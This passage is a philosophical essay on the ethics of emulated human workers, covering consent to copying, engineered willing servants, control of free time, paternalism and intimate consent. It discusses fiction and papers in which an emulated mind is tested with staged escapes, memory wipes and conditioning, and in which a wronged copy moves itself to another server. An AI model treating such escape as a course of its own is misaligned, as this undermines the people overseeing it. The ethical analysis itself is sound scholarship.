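If copies are new people, the form is a contract that one person signed for another. The law already deals with people who sign on behalf of someone who doesn't exist yet. In the English case of *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), the founders of a hotel company ordered wine in its name before they had set it up. The company later failed, and the court made the founders pay for the wine themselves because their signatures could not bind a company that did not yet exist. Parents can sign for their children, but only for the child's benefit, and they can't commit a child to a career. An original who takes a fee for her copies' labour has a clear conflict of interest, because she is paid for work that they do.

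The form binds Mara least if the original signed it years ago with only a vague idea of the job, and an agreement she made a minute ago is much harder to dismiss. Suppose that at 8:59 Mara, already running, agrees to let the company copy her at nine. One of the two, the spur, will reconcile a ledger and end at ten, and the other will have the day off. Both remember agreeing, and neither has had time to change much as a person. If Mara expected that she might find herself as either one, she has consented to being copied about as well as anyone can, but if she agreed because she pictured herself having the day off, she was agreeing on someone else's behalf. In both cases, the spur can still change her mind shortly before ten.

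### Two men who lost control of their files

The short story "Lena", which qntm published on his website in 2021, takes the form of an encyclopedia article from the future about the first human brain image that anyone could run. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, let researchers scan him in 2031, and the scan did not harm him. For years people asked him, or an organisation he had founded, before they copied the image. Then he learned that others were sharing it and experimenting on it without permission. He tried to stop them, but American courts ruled that he had no right to control how anyone used it. The image became the most widely copied brain image in the world.

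The article describes the result in the flat tone of a user guide. Most other images panic soon after they start, but Acevedo's wakes up in a good mood and wants to help, which makes it unusually convenient. Operators found by repeated experiment that it cooperates best if they tell it the year is 2033, early enough for the research to seem exciting. They also hide from it that the biological Acevedo has died. Each instance therefore agrees to work on the basis of lies that the operators chose by experimenting on earlier instances. The title refers to Lena Forsén, a model who agreed to pose for *Playboy*, but whose photograph engineers took from a 1972 issue and used for decades to test image-processing software.

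DataPacRat's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* is a story in the form of a software manual, set in 2040. Its narrator, LoadBear, died in 2028, and a society of enthusiasts had his frozen brain scanned in 2037. He wants above all to avoid permanent deletion, and reckons that the more copies of him exist, the safer he is. So his running copies have agreed to let anybody download his first saved state and run it free of charge, on these terms:

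- He may owe a reasonable debt for being started, but he must have a reasonable chance of paying it off. Otherwise his owner has to free him.
- Nobody may torture him.
- He must have uncensored contact with at least one of seven outside bodies, which include the Government of Canada and a network of other LoadBears.
- Nobody may edit his mind without his permission, unless a recognised third party confirms that the law allows it in that case.
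- Nobody may roll him back without his prior consent, since a full rollback is much the same as deleting him.
- No agreement that he makes while drunk counts, because consent requires a competent mind.

Owners may slow him down as much as they like. If they get tired of him, LoadBear recommends that they pause him and store his file. Storage costs about $200, compared with $20,000 for the working memory to run him. They can instead pass the file to someone who will keep it. They should also stop charging interest on his debt while he is paused.

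LoadBear gives owners several reasons to comply. A copy without outside contact has no incentive to cooperate. If an owner breaks the terms, the copy will consider himself free and probably try to move to another server. Anyone who runs copies in secret must eventually delete them to avoid discovery, and could in some places face charges of kidnapping, murder, genocide or copyright infringement. The copies also have a reason to honor the terms, because a record of honesty makes strangers more willing to run LoadBear.

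The threat to stop work is weaker than LoadBear makes it sound, and an owner who has read the rest of the manual has little reason to fear it. LoadBear explains there that an isolated copy carries on with whatever tasks keep him running and does not particularly suffer from loneliness. One copy lost his connection and went on with his project for thirty subjective years before he started looking for a way out.

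Outside contact is the most important term, because a copy who can report abuse can ask somebody to enforce the others. But an owner may be able to fake that contact. LoadBear devised passwords so his copies could recognise one another, but anyone can now download the mind that contains them, so they are no longer secret. An owner could study the file and write convincing letters that appear to come from the network of other LoadBears. Of the copies the network knows about, 2,387 are running and 182 have missed their check-ins, but it can't count copies whose owners never told anybody about them.

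In the story, it is the police who rescue mistreated copies. A human-trafficking ring tried to edit its LoadBears so they would not report the worst of its business. The edits did not work as intended, the police raided the ring, and twenty damaged copies survived. Acevedo had no such help, because the courts had decided that his image was not his to control. LoadBear's terms have one advantage that doesn't depend on the courts. An honest owner can rent the hardware to run him for about $1.60 per hour of work, so few people have much to gain by cheating.

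A new LoadBear has not agreed to any of this. He wakes with memories that stop at his death, and a script informs him that he is an emulation and that the terms are in effect. Other copies signed for him, much as the hotel's founders signed for their company. They are better placed to do this than most people who sign for others, because they started from the same saved state and may well have worked off similar debts. But the manual mentions copies who went through "quite different humiliating indentures" and share tips when they meet.

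### Minds made to want the job

An owner who doesn't want to ask for consent could try to build a worker who would never refuse. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends this. Bradley and Saad describe his thought experiment, the Person-o-matic, a machine that makes a person to any specification at the press of a button. Petersen thinks it is permissible to order a person who desires above all else to serve us, and who would therefore spend her life doing what she most wants to do.

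Mark Walker calls the making of willing servants a form of enslavement. Bales (2024) points out in *Against Willing Servitude* that the usual objections to slavery concern people who are owned or forced to work, and willing servants need be neither. They would keep working even if nobody owned them and they were free to leave. To find out whether anything is still wrong, Bales imagines artificial servants who are as intelligent as humans, happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. All their desires are connected with serving, and they are created that way, so nobody has overwritten an earlier personality.

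Bales argues that making willing servants would still impair their autonomy, or self-government. Such a servant vacuums because someone wants a clean room and cooks because someone wants dinner. All her aims derive from another person's. Bales compares her with the deferential wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Chomanski thinks the wife's problem is obsessiveness. Bales thinks it is servility, which shows a lack of self-respect, and he points out that even the wife has some wishes of her own.

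This argument works only for someone who wants to serve for its own sake. A worker who loves reconciling ledgers has a desire of her own that happens to be useful. Bales accepts this, and for her he relies on a different argument, about where the desire came from. He borrows the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of two students, Ann and Beth. Ann is naturally industrious, while Beth becomes so only when the dean hypnotises her and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. The two are then alike in every relevant way, yet only Ann seems to govern herself.

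Parents also shape desires, for example by steering a child towards the family business. Mele distinguishes the cases by asking whether the person could shed the desire. Humans may be stuck with hunger and a need for warmth, but they can lose many of their other desires, while nothing in Bales's servants would ever make them stop wanting to serve. Bales prefers to ask whether the maker respected the servant as an agent, and thinks that making someone into a tool for one's own wishes fails that test. He allows that a being with some desire to serve and plenty of other interests might be autonomous. He also admits to assuming that a person's history and relationships affect her autonomy. Some philosophers deny this, and if only a person's present state of mind matters, Beth is as free as Ann.

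Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom both papers discuss, concentrate on sacrifice. Their Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument whose makers gave it an overwhelming wish to dive into the sun and send back data. It knows they designed it this way and is delighted. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if the data are trivial, the probe lacks self-respect and its makers were wrong to create it. A probe that dived to save a city would look more like a brave firefighter. As Bales notes, their argument leaves out servants whose work matters or who don't have to die for it.

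Chomanski argues that people who build servants of this kind show a vice, manipulativeness, much like an advertiser whose subliminal messages nearly always work. He concedes that the servants might do more good than harm and that, on some theories, they would be fully autonomous. It is difficult to say how strong a push must be to count as manipulation. He thinks that building a mind with an 80 per cent chance of choosing service is still manipulative, but he is unsure about 60 or 51 per cent. He also says more about the maker's character than about what the servant has lost. But his argument has the advantage of not depending on a shared sense of horror, since he reports that many of his students firmly support building such servants when they first hear of the idea.

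Someone defending the creation of willing servants can reply that the servants have no complaint, because they would not exist without this plan. This reply succeeds only if an action must make somebody worse off to be wrong. Bales gives a counterexample in which a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. She may end up no worse off, but he should have left her order alone. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. The couple act wrongly even though the child may have a life worth living.

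Unlike a willing servant, however, Kavka's child would want to be free. Bales answers that creating a person without one of the central goods of a flourishing life can wrong them, and he counts autonomy among those goods. Petersen's supporters can deny that autonomy is good for someone who will never miss it. More examples can't easily settle this disagreement, because in most real cases the people who lacked autonomy missed it.

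Petersen also compares servants with labradors, which breeders have shaped to enjoy fetching. Bales replies that labradors have many desires unrelated to human wishes, and often want to keep fetching long after their owners have had enough. Emulated workers are even further than labradors from the blank start that Petersen's argument needs. Mara already had a sister, a sense of humour and a settled dislike of weekend work when she started the job. To make her a willing servant, the company would have to brainwash her, as the dean did Beth. Bales sets such brainwashing aside as a separate problem, and a defence of the Person-o-matic does not support it.

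### Emma's agreement

Bradley and Saad's emulation, Emma, falls between Mara and the Person-o-matic's servants. In their story, set in 2080, governments have responded to a series of catastrophes by banning AI systems more advanced than the best of 2030, so a company called OpenMind emulates brains instead. It combines scans from thousands of volunteers, so Emma is not a copy of anyone. At first she can barely think, but after millions of subjective years of trial and error she reasons like an ordinary adult.

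OpenMind won't sell her until it believes her goals are safe for humanity. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, observes what she does, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind if she chooses badly. It induces stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having such thoughts. By the end she holds the company's values deeply, and they feel like her own. Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing and surveillance. They then ask whether obtaining her consent could justify the process, and raise four objections.

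The most basic problem is timing, because OpenMind wants Emma to consent to the process that creates her. It can't ask the finished Emma before she exists, and the confused mind it starts with can't understand the question. The volunteers eagerly agreed to be scanned, but their agreement covers Emma even less than an original's agreement covers her copy, since Emma isn't any of them.

Consent should also be informed, but the tests work only if Emma believes they are real. People sometimes agree in advance to take part in psychology experiments that involve deception, and the researchers explain everything afterwards. This arrangement might justify deceiving Emma once, if she were already able to agree, but not a programme that keeps erasing her memory, because she would forget both the agreement and the explanation.

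OpenMind also engineered Emma's agreement. Bradley and Saad think that this alone is morally dubious when the treatment would ordinarily do severe harm and isn't mainly for her benefit. They say it also raises the standard of evidence, just as doctors need much better evidence of informed consent before they take a kidney for a stranger than before a routine procedure that helps the patient. In Emma's case better evidence may be impossible to get, because the better OpenMind becomes at producing minds that agree, the less anyone can learn from their agreement.

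Her consent may not last, either. Her psychology changes drastically during the process, so she might agree at one stage and not at the next. OpenMind could keep asking, but one stage of her training fits about ten million subjective years into less than two calendar years. If that were a single continuous run and a manager asked her every morning, about fourteen thousand subjective years would pass between questions.

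Paying the emulated worker would be better than not paying her, but Bradley and Saad doubt that pay could make up for missing consent, because she has had no real chance to work for anyone else. They also don't think a pleasant life would cancel the wrongs done to her. They quote Schwitzgebel's remark that he couldn't justify punching a colleague in the nose by saying he had once supported her pay rise.

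These objections apply with less force to Mara. Her company could have asked her original about the scan, and can ask her now about the job. It can tell her the truth, because knowing what year it is wouldn't stop her from working as a bookkeeper. If it doesn't edit her, her values will change no faster than anyone else's. The objection that owners can engineer consent still applies, because they can also do this by choosing whom to copy.

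### One compliant worker, a thousand times over

Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should put a digital mind to work without its informed consent, if it is capable of consenting. They add that such consent won't reliably protect even minds as capable as human adults, partly because minds could be designed to agree. They also warn that, even without such design, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, because employers would pay for compliance.

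Suppose a firm needs a thousand accountants and interviews a thousand equally skilled emulations, each of which has to pay 98 a day for hardware. The firm offers 105 a day for fourteen hours' work, with no days off and no calls to friends. 999 of them refuse and hold out for 130 a day and free evenings. The other, Noel, doesn't much mind losing his evenings and accepts.

If the firm couldn't copy Noel, it would hire him at 105 a day and pay the other 999 people what they asked, for a total of 129,975 a day. With his permission, it makes 999 copies of him instead and pays 105,000 a day. Every copy remembers accepting the terms and would accept them again. All the workers have therefore consented, even though 99.9 per cent of the people the firm asked turned the job down. No one has lied to the workers, threatened them or edited them.

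The other 999 accountants now have to match Noel's terms or find different work. If they match him, they consent too. The offer could also fall below 105, because the firm is looking for the lowest one that anyone in the pool would accept, and the more people it scans, the lower that is likely to be. Among a hundred thousand accountants, it might find one who would take 99. In an ordinary labour market, that person would fill one post and hardly affect anybody else's pay.

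Hanson would object that docile workers tend to be less productive, so firms would have reason to copy someone else. That may protect workers from timid competitors, but Noel could undercut them without being timid, just by wanting less than they do. LoadBear, for example, likes his own company so much that he recommends himself for projects whose isolation would drive more sociable emulations insane. One question in his manual comes from somebody who has lost a job to a LoadBear on "a much smaller paycheque". LoadBear sympathises and suggests lobbying for a basic income or a minimum wage. Acevedo's image is popular for a related reason, since it wakes up eager to help when most others panic.

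If Noel and his copies really do like the arrangement, that is a serious argument for allowing it, because a ban would overrule a thousand competent adults. But they could all like it and still get less than they could have, if the firm would have paid 130 to anyone who insisted. Some may also come to dislike it. Noel agreed after one interview, and a copy in his third year without a day off may want evenings off after all. By then he is competing with a new copy of Noel as he was on the morning of the interview, who doesn't want evenings off.

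Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. They don't object in principle to giving minds particular motives, but they want to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve, because an owner could engineer the approval. For workers, this suggests minimum terms that can't be waived, just as people can't waive the minimum wage even if they would gladly accept less pay. They mention minimum wages and safety rules among the laws that may have to apply inside computers.

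A minimum of 130 a day and free evenings would protect the 999 people who turned the job down. Noel would lose his only advantage over them, and he might reasonably complain about that. The minimum would also need enforcing, and an inspector could not tell from the contracts alone that anything had been wrong. The inspector would learn more from the 999, but the firm has no reason to keep a record of them.

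## Control of free time and consent to private activities

Noel, the accountant who didn't much mind losing his evenings, at least knew what he was agreeing to. Mara's contract gives her evenings and weekends off, but the company controls her clock, so it can follow the contract and still leave her no free time.

The crudest way for an owner to deny an emulated worker free time is to pause her at six on Friday and resume her at eight on Monday. The office calendar shows that she had the weekend off, but she went straight from Friday afternoon to Monday morning.

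A more careful company would give her one real weekend by the sea and save her state on the Sunday night. Every Monday it would start her from that saved state and run her for five days. She would arrive rested each week, and after a year she would have worked fifty-two weeks and had one weekend, which she would remember each Monday as having just ended. She would also lose whatever she learned during the week, so this method works best for jobs with nothing to learn, such as typing up receipts.

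An hour off counts as free time only if Mara lives through it, decides how to spend it, and nobody later removes it from her memory without her agreement. The contract would have to measure the hour in the time she experiences.

Even then, the company can choose how fast that clock runs. Hanson expects emulations usually to run faster at leisure than at work. An hour of Mara's leisure costs the company about the same at either speed, and the faster speed gets her back to work sooner. If Mara works at ordinary human speed and then has fourteen hours off at fourteen times that speed, she experiences all fourteen hours but is back at her desk an hour after she left. But her sister lives at ordinary speed, so Mara's four-hour evening lasts only about seventeen minutes for her sister and anyone else at that speed she might want to ring.

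An owner can even win at games by lowering an emulation's clock speed. LoadBear, the emulation who wrote a manual for his own owners, advises anyone who keeps losing to him at video games to slow him down until the score is acceptable.

### Why an owner would pay for leisure

Free time costs money because the machine has to run even when the worker isn't earning. In a comment on Caplan's Econlib post, James Oswald asked why anyone would leave an emulated chef running once it had come up with the recipe. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Emulations in those jobs would have to keep working for a long time, and a mind copied from a human presumably can't do that without rest.

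Hanson's emulations spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds that prevent direct violence. Most of them still want love, and the most productive tend to be married. Since emulations don't need sex to reproduce, Hanson thinks it will be more a matter of individual choice, and that some may suppress their sex drive, as in eunuchs. He also predicts "open-source lovers", whom Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes as specialists with extraordinary erotic skills. It matters a great deal who does the suppressing, because an employer who turns down a worker's sex drive has edited her mind, whereas a worker who does it herself in order to concentrate has made an unusual private choice.

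Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates how well emulations would live. The docile people Caplan expects firms to copy would be "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He also asks why firms wouldn't threaten them with hunger, exhaustion and pain. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests it isn't very effective. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan thinks the fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

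Caplan's argument is stronger for workers who can't leave, since Hanson's evidence comes from workers who can. But both men are predicting what owners would find profitable, which doesn't settle how much free time a worker should have. Even a humble workaholic has an hour or two that he thinks of as his own, and a firm isn't entitled to that time just because it chose him for wanting so little.

### LoadBear's week

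According to his manual, LoadBear run straight from the scan can spend at most 25 per cent of his time on a job (42 of the 168 hours in a week) and sleeps for 40 per cent. A program called SleepCompression cuts his sleep to 10 per cent and, with some other adjustments, lets him work a little over half the time. The table rounds this to half and uses his estimate that renting the hardware costs about $7,000 a year, or 80 cents an hour, whether or not he is working.

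| | Straight from the scan | With sleep compressed | With no free time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 42 hours | 84 hours | 151.2 hours |
| Sleep | 67.2 hours | 16.8 hours | 16.8 hours |
| Free time | 58.8 hours | 67.2 hours | 0 |
| Hardware cost per hour of work | $3.20 | $1.60 | $0.89 |

Compressing LoadBear's sleep frees 50.4 hours a week. Work takes 42 of them, or five-sixths, and he keeps the other 8.4. That gives him over an hour more free time a day than before, though less time to dream. The right-hand column shows what an owner stands to gain by cutting LoadBear's free time, since every hour he gives up makes his work cheaper. That column is not in the manual, and LoadBear would presumably break down if anyone tried it.

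Whether one hour in six is a fair share depends on how LoadBear came to accept it. SleepCompression changes how his mind works, so under his terms an owner needs his permission to install it, and he could refuse unless he gets half the hours. The owner might object that he pays for the machine, but LoadBear owes him for it. The extra hours are also worth money to LoadBear, because any working hours the owner doesn't use can be auctioned through a job site.

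LoadBears who have won their freedom seem to work just as hard. One of them advises newly freed copies that anyone who works less than twelve hours a day is doing it wrong, which comes to the same 84 hours a week. But his readers have to compete with the whole world to pay for their electricity, so this isn't good evidence of how much LoadBear would like to work. He also tells them to charge at least $2 an hour rather than $1, because they are still human and need time off.

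LoadBear spends his free time reading, playing video games, trying out the sensations of unfamiliar bodies, walking in virtual forests, and making art or telling stories. He notes that these activities take very little processing beyond what it takes to run him at all. An owner can therefore object on grounds of expense to how much free time LoadBear has, but not to what he does with it.

### Whether it affects her work

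An owner who gives a worker free time may still want a say in how the worker spends it. Mara's company might argue that her private life affects her work. The Ford Motor Company once acted on that argument by using more than a hundred investigators to look into its workers' private lives.

In January 1914 Henry Ford announced a wage of five dollars a day, about twice the usual pay for unskilled car workers in Detroit. According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, he did this partly because he thought men with money troubles at home would be distracted at work. But only about $2.70 of this was basic pay. *Fordist Applied Research in the Era of the Five-Dollar Day* (Loizides and Sonnad, 2004) explains that a worker got the other $2.30 only if the company's Sociological Department approved of how he lived.

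Ford's investigators visited workers' homes and asked the neighbours whether a man drank and when he went to bed. They wanted to see bank statements, rent receipts and marriage certificates. The Henry Ford's *Factory Facts from Ford* adds that they checked children's school attendance and looked for divorce filings. A man who failed lost his bonus. If he reformed within thirty days he got all of it back, but after sixty days he got only 75 per cent, and after five months 25 per cent. If he still hadn't reformed at six months, the company told him to go somewhere else. About 60 per cent of workers qualified for the bonus in early 1914 and about 90 per cent by 1916. Workers put up with the intrusion because the money was so good, according to The Henry Ford.

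Henry Ford claimed that the plan worked, saying that output in motor assembly had risen from 85 units an hour to 105 and that his investigators had observed a "remarkable epidemic of house cleaning". But he said this within weeks of the announcement, when the investigators had barely begun, and doubled pay seems a likelier cause of the rise in output than cleaner houses. Samuel Marquis, who later ran the department, denied that a worker's share had any connection with his labour. Marquis had a motive to say this, because the company wanted people to see the money as a gift. But if he was right, the inspections had little to do with work.

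The argument that private life affects work can also justify too much. The first group Ford sacked after setting up the department was 700 Eastern Orthodox workers who had missed work to celebrate Christmas on their own church's date.

Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) compares the ordinary American workplace to a small dictatorship. She calls a government private when it can give people orders and punish them without having to tell them why. Anderson accepts much of the economists' explanation of why firms have bosses, which is that somebody has to coordinate the work and no contract can list everything a worker may need to do. But this doesn't explain why a boss should have power over a worker's politics or choice of sexual partner, which have nothing to do with efficiency. American employers have this power because they may dismiss most people for any reason the law doesn't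 specifically forbid. Only about half of American workers have even partial protection for what they say off duty. Penn State University threatened to charge its staff $100 a month if they didn't answer a health survey with questions about their sexual conduct and pregnancy plans.

Anderson points out that the Industrial Revolution could have freed workers from this sort of rule, because it moved paid work from the household to the factory. Mara's employer has in effect moved it back, since the same servers run her office and her flat. British workers in the mid-nineteenth century fought even harder for a shorter working day than for higher wages, and Anderson thinks they wanted some hours in which nobody gave them orders. Unlike Mara, they could spend those hours somewhere their employer didn't own.

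A New York law that took effect in 1993 protects what employees do in their free time. According to KMM's *New Law Protects New York Employees From Discrimination* (1992), it grew out of the tobacco lobby's efforts to protect smokers. The text, which is on the New York State Senate's website, covers much more than smoking. An employer may not sack or penalise someone for any lawful, unpaid leisure activity, including sports, hobbies, reading and watching films, as long as it takes place outside working hours, off the employer's premises and without the employer's equipment or other property.

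Mara can't meet the last two conditions because her armchair, her bath and the brain she reads novels with all run on the employer's equipment. If the law treated her as an employee, it would protect her only once she rented a machine from somebody else. A version for emulations would have to exempt the hardware a worker lives on, much as a decent law on company housing would treat a miner's cottage as his home rather than part of the mine.

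The exceptions in New York's law carry over much better. The law doesn't protect leisure that creates a material conflict of interest with the employer's business. An employer may also act against a worker who uses cannabis if she shows specific symptoms at work that reduce her performance. John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty*, where he argued that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

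If Mara makes mistakes on Monday, the company can discuss them with her. It has less reason than a human worker's employer to ask about Sunday night, because it can offer her SleepCompression, which gives an emulation the benefits of sleep instantly. A tired accountant who agrees to use it could be fit for work by nine.

Controlling a worker's free time can also make his work worse. LoadBear warns that owners who restrict his off-hours may be interfering with what keeps him sane and with the rewards that make him work hard. He asks owners to imagine living under someone who could watch everything they did and end them at will, and who insisted that they never make that person uncomfortable. They would have to check themselves every waking moment. LoadBear recommends starting with a conversation about boundaries. He says owners who can't accept that the worker has his own desires should reconsider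 having such authority over an adult, and refers them to the instructions for putting a worker into storage.

### Whether it harms anyone else

The company has a much better case if Mara's private life hurts other people. If she sells a client's accounts to a friend or breaks into other people's computers, it makes no difference that she does it in her free time. Anyone may try to stop her, and the company is well placed to do so because she runs on its servers.

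It may be unclear whether anyone in a virtual flat can be hurt. Suppose Mara relaxes by throwing plates at a waiter. If he is only scenery, nobody is hurt. Hanson thinks it would usually cost far too much to put actively intelligent characters into virtual worlds, so most waiters would be scenery. But if Mara has obtained somebody's saved state and is running a real person as her waiter, she has become an owner herself, and what she does in her free time is no longer a purely private matter.

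LoadBear considers an owner who has looked in on his off-hours and found them "really freaky". He answers that everyone involved consented. He adds that exploring what is possible in a virtual world is a normal part of maintaining the mind, even if the same acts would be disgusting, illegal or impossible in a physical one. If he is right that everyone consented, the owner can't claim that the activities had a victim, and the owner's own discomfort is a different kind of complaint.

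### For her own good

A company that cannot show that Mara's private activities harm her work or other people may say that it is protecting her from herself. Interfering with someone against her will for her own good is called paternalism. Mill rejected it for competent adults. In his example, others may warn a man about to cross a risky bridge, but they may not hold him back.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a more detailed rule, which he called soft paternalism. It lets others stop a person from harming herself only when her choice isn't really voluntary, or when they need time to find out whether it is. Someone who drinks poison because she thinks it is lemonade hasn't chosen to drink poison. Feinberg wanted stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the possible harm was greater or harder to undo. If the evidence is strong enough, others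 have to let the person go ahead, however foolish they think she is.

Under either view, the company has very little say over Mara's evenings. If she didn't know that a part of the virtual world would corrupt her memory, the company could stop her from entering it, but once she knows, it has to let her decide. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide, and an owner who accepts that right will struggle to justify controlling a much smaller decision, such as how late she stays up.

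Much of what Mara does in private needs nobody's consent, so owners can't avoid the conclusion above for those activities by saying that she can't validly consent to them. Consent is permission for what somebody else does. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to cut into their body, and Mara needs a friend's consent to kiss him, but she doesn't need her own consent to sing. LoadBear can reprogram his virtual body so that it never has to urinate, but he occasionally makes a tree and urinates on it anyway, just because he can, and nobody else is involved who could give or refuse permission.

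So an owner who wants to interfere with something Mara does alone has to show that she didn't know what she was doing or couldn't weigh it up, not just that consent is missing. When another person takes part, each needs the other's consent, and the owner can ask whether Mara is able to give it.

### If she can agree to work

The company already relies on Mara's ability to consent. It says that she freely agreed to do bookkeeping ten hours a day, and it has let her agree to copying. Suppose it now tells her that she isn't competent to agree to a game of cards with Tomas, an emulated auditor in the same building, for stakes they can both afford. Agreeing to the job meant weighing years of her life, her debts and her dependence on the company's machine, which takes much more judgment than agreeing to a game of cards. If she was competent to do that, she is competent to agree to the game. If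 she isn't, her agreement to work was also invalid, and the company has spent years profiting from an adult who couldn't consent to the work.

This shows that the company can't rely on Mara's consent to work while dismissing her consent to what she does after hours. It must give up either its claim that she agreed to work or its claim that it may control her leisure because her consent isn't valid. The argument doesn't prove that she is competent.

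Competence depends on the decision, as the company could point out. Doctors assess whether a patient can make a particular decision, and a brilliant accountant may be unable to think clearly about gambling. But the company would then need evidence about Mara and gambling, such as a history of losing her wages and begging for help to stop. It couldn't rely on a general rule that emulations lack judgment, because that rule would also cover bookkeeping. Feinberg's sliding scale doesn't help the company much either. It requires the most evidence for choices that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and agreeing to let a company copy her is more dangerous and harder to reverse than playing cards. The scale would matter if Mara wanted to make a permanent change to her own mind for fun, because she could be competent to take a job and still not understand what such a change involves.

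American law lets eighteen-year-olds join the army but not buy beer. Mara's company might cite this to defend treating a worker as fit for dangerous work but unfit for ordinary leisure. Many people think the American rule is simply inconsistent. Its better defenders point to road deaths, which make it partly a rule about harm to others, and an elected legislature passed it for everyone of that age. A company that declares its own worker competent whenever that is profitable is in a much weaker position.

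A more radical reply is that neither consent is valid. Mara needs the company's machine to stay alive, so perhaps she can't freely agree to anything it proposes. Anderson offers a useful comparison with coverture, the old law under which women lost the right to own property and make contracts when they married. Women agreed to marry, but they had no say in what marriage meant, and Anderson concludes that "consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself". If the same is true of Mara's job, the company can no longer use her consent to justify the work, and it gains no authority over her evenings. Her singing never depended on consent, and pressure from the company doesn't invalidate what she agrees to do with Tomas, because he can't switch her off. If she really lacked the competence to consent, she would need a guardian other than the company.

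The company might say instead that Mara's tastes are not her own, because somebody edited them. An edit can undermine consent. But if the company made her cheerful about overtime, her agreement to overtime is suspect, whatever we conclude about her taste for cards. If it edited only her private tastes, it caused the problem and shouldn't be able to use it to justify further control. It would be better to tell her about the edit and let her reverse it, with help from someone the company doesn't employ. She may decide to keep the taste, as people do with habits their parents drilled into them. Until she has had that chance, others should be careful about relying on consent that depends on the edit.

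### Intimacy

Mara and Tomas, who used to play cards together, are now lovers. Both are competent adults, and either can say no and go home, so they don't need the company's permission. If Tomas audits Mara's ledgers, the company has a real conflict of interest, which it can resolve by giving him someone else's ledgers to audit instead of ending the affair.

Copying complicates consent. If the company starts a second Tomas from last night's saved state, he remembers being in love with Mara and has some reason to think she loves him. But she gave her consent to the first Tomas, so the second has to ask for himself, and she would have to ask him too. Hanson suggests that emulations will avoid such trouble by having only one copy of any person in each social setting.

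It is sadder if the company rolls Tomas back to a state from before they met, because Mara still remembers their year together. His earlier consent doesn't carry over, since he has no memory of the relationship and may not want it this time. Mara would also know which jokes he liked before, and she ought to tell him that she knows.

LoadBear is open to intimacy with his owner. He lists sex among the services he can perform with a suitable robot body, and he is as willing to explore it as any other part of experience. He objects to being ordered to feel something. A LoadBear will consider almost any edit if asked, but if an owner imposes one along the lines of "love me!", he regards it as deletion and replacement by a different program. DataPacRat, who wrote the story, is more pessimistic about owners in his working notes. He had looked at interactive stories that strangers write together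 online. In some of them, complete power over another person typically led to embarrassing or sexual situations for the weaker one, and he concluded that some LoadBears would suffer the same.

An owner can pause Mara, edit her or delete her, and she knows it. If he asks her for sex, she might say yes because she likes him or because she is afraid to say no, and he can't reliably tell which. After a few years, she might not be able to tell either. In *Robot sex and consent* (2017), Frank and Nyholm ask whether designers could make humanoid robots capable of consenting to sex, and whether they should, and consider reasons on both sides. A robot that can consent must also be able to refuse, and its designer has a good deal of control over how often it does. Mara's ability to refuse came from the person she was copied from, so nobody designed it, but an owner who can edit her can weaken it.

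People tend to think that sex without consent is wrong with a human or an animal but acceptable with a robot. *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* rejects three explanations for this difference. Mara's case does not raise the same puzzle, because she is a conscious adult who can say yes or no, and she has the same claim as anyone else to have her refusal respected.

Many laws forbid prison guards to have sex with prisoners, even if the prisoner agrees, because guards have too much control over prisoners' lives. A similar rule should cover Mara's owner and any employee who can reach her controls. It need not cover a receptionist in another department who can't pause her. If the owner thinks he and Mara are in love, he can give her saved state to an independent trustee and help her move to another company's machine before asking her out.

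If the owner's power undermines Mara's consent to sex, it also undermines her consent to work to some extent, which is why an agreement to work needs a real right to leave. But an outsider can check a worker's hours and pay, and the law can set a minimum for both, whereas no minimum standard could make unwanted sex acceptable. Consent to sex depends entirely on each person's freedom to refuse at that moment, so it needs more protection from the owner's power than consent to bookkeeping does.

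### Drink, danger and the last ten minutes

On Friday evening Mara saves her state, gets extremely drunk on virtual gin and arranges for the company to restore her on Saturday morning with no memory of it. DataPacRat's notes describe a similar arrangement, in which an emulation publicly agrees that a copy will run for a fixed number of hours and then disappear, after which a fresh instance will start from the backup. One use he suggests is doing whatever you like without fear of embarrassment.

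If she drinks alone, no one else needs to consent, and she was sober when she agreed to the rollback. But at two in the morning she may decide that this is the best night of her life and that she wants to remember it. Under LoadBear's terms a drunken agreement doesn't count, and the company could say that her drunken change of mind doesn't count either. However, going ahead with a rollback after someone objects is much worse than delaying it. The company should let her sober up, which might take only a few seconds in a virtual body, and ask her again. If she still wants to forget, it can restore her then.

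Other people at the party need to be more careful. Mara can't validly consent to sex while very drunk, and the planned rollback makes it easier to take advantage of her because she won't be able to complain the next day. She would be safer storing the drunken state with a friend than having it deleted, so that somebody who remembers what happened still exists.

Dangerous sports look safer for emulations than for humans. Suppose Mara climbs virtual cliffs without a rope and has set them so that a fall is fatal. If the company saves her state every five subjective minutes, it restores the last copy after a fall, and she loses at most five minutes of memories. Her employer has less reason to object than a human climber's employer, who would lose the climber's training if she died.

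Feinberg's scale also counts in her favour, since a saved state makes the outcome easier to undo, but it doesn't undo everything. The instance that falls is terrified as she falls, and if the world is realistic enough she may be badly hurt before she ends. She gets no benefit from a copy on the ledge who remembers none of it. Mara can reasonably accept that risk for herself, as human climbers do, but she should understand that she may be the one who falls. She also needs a way to stop the simulation halfway down.

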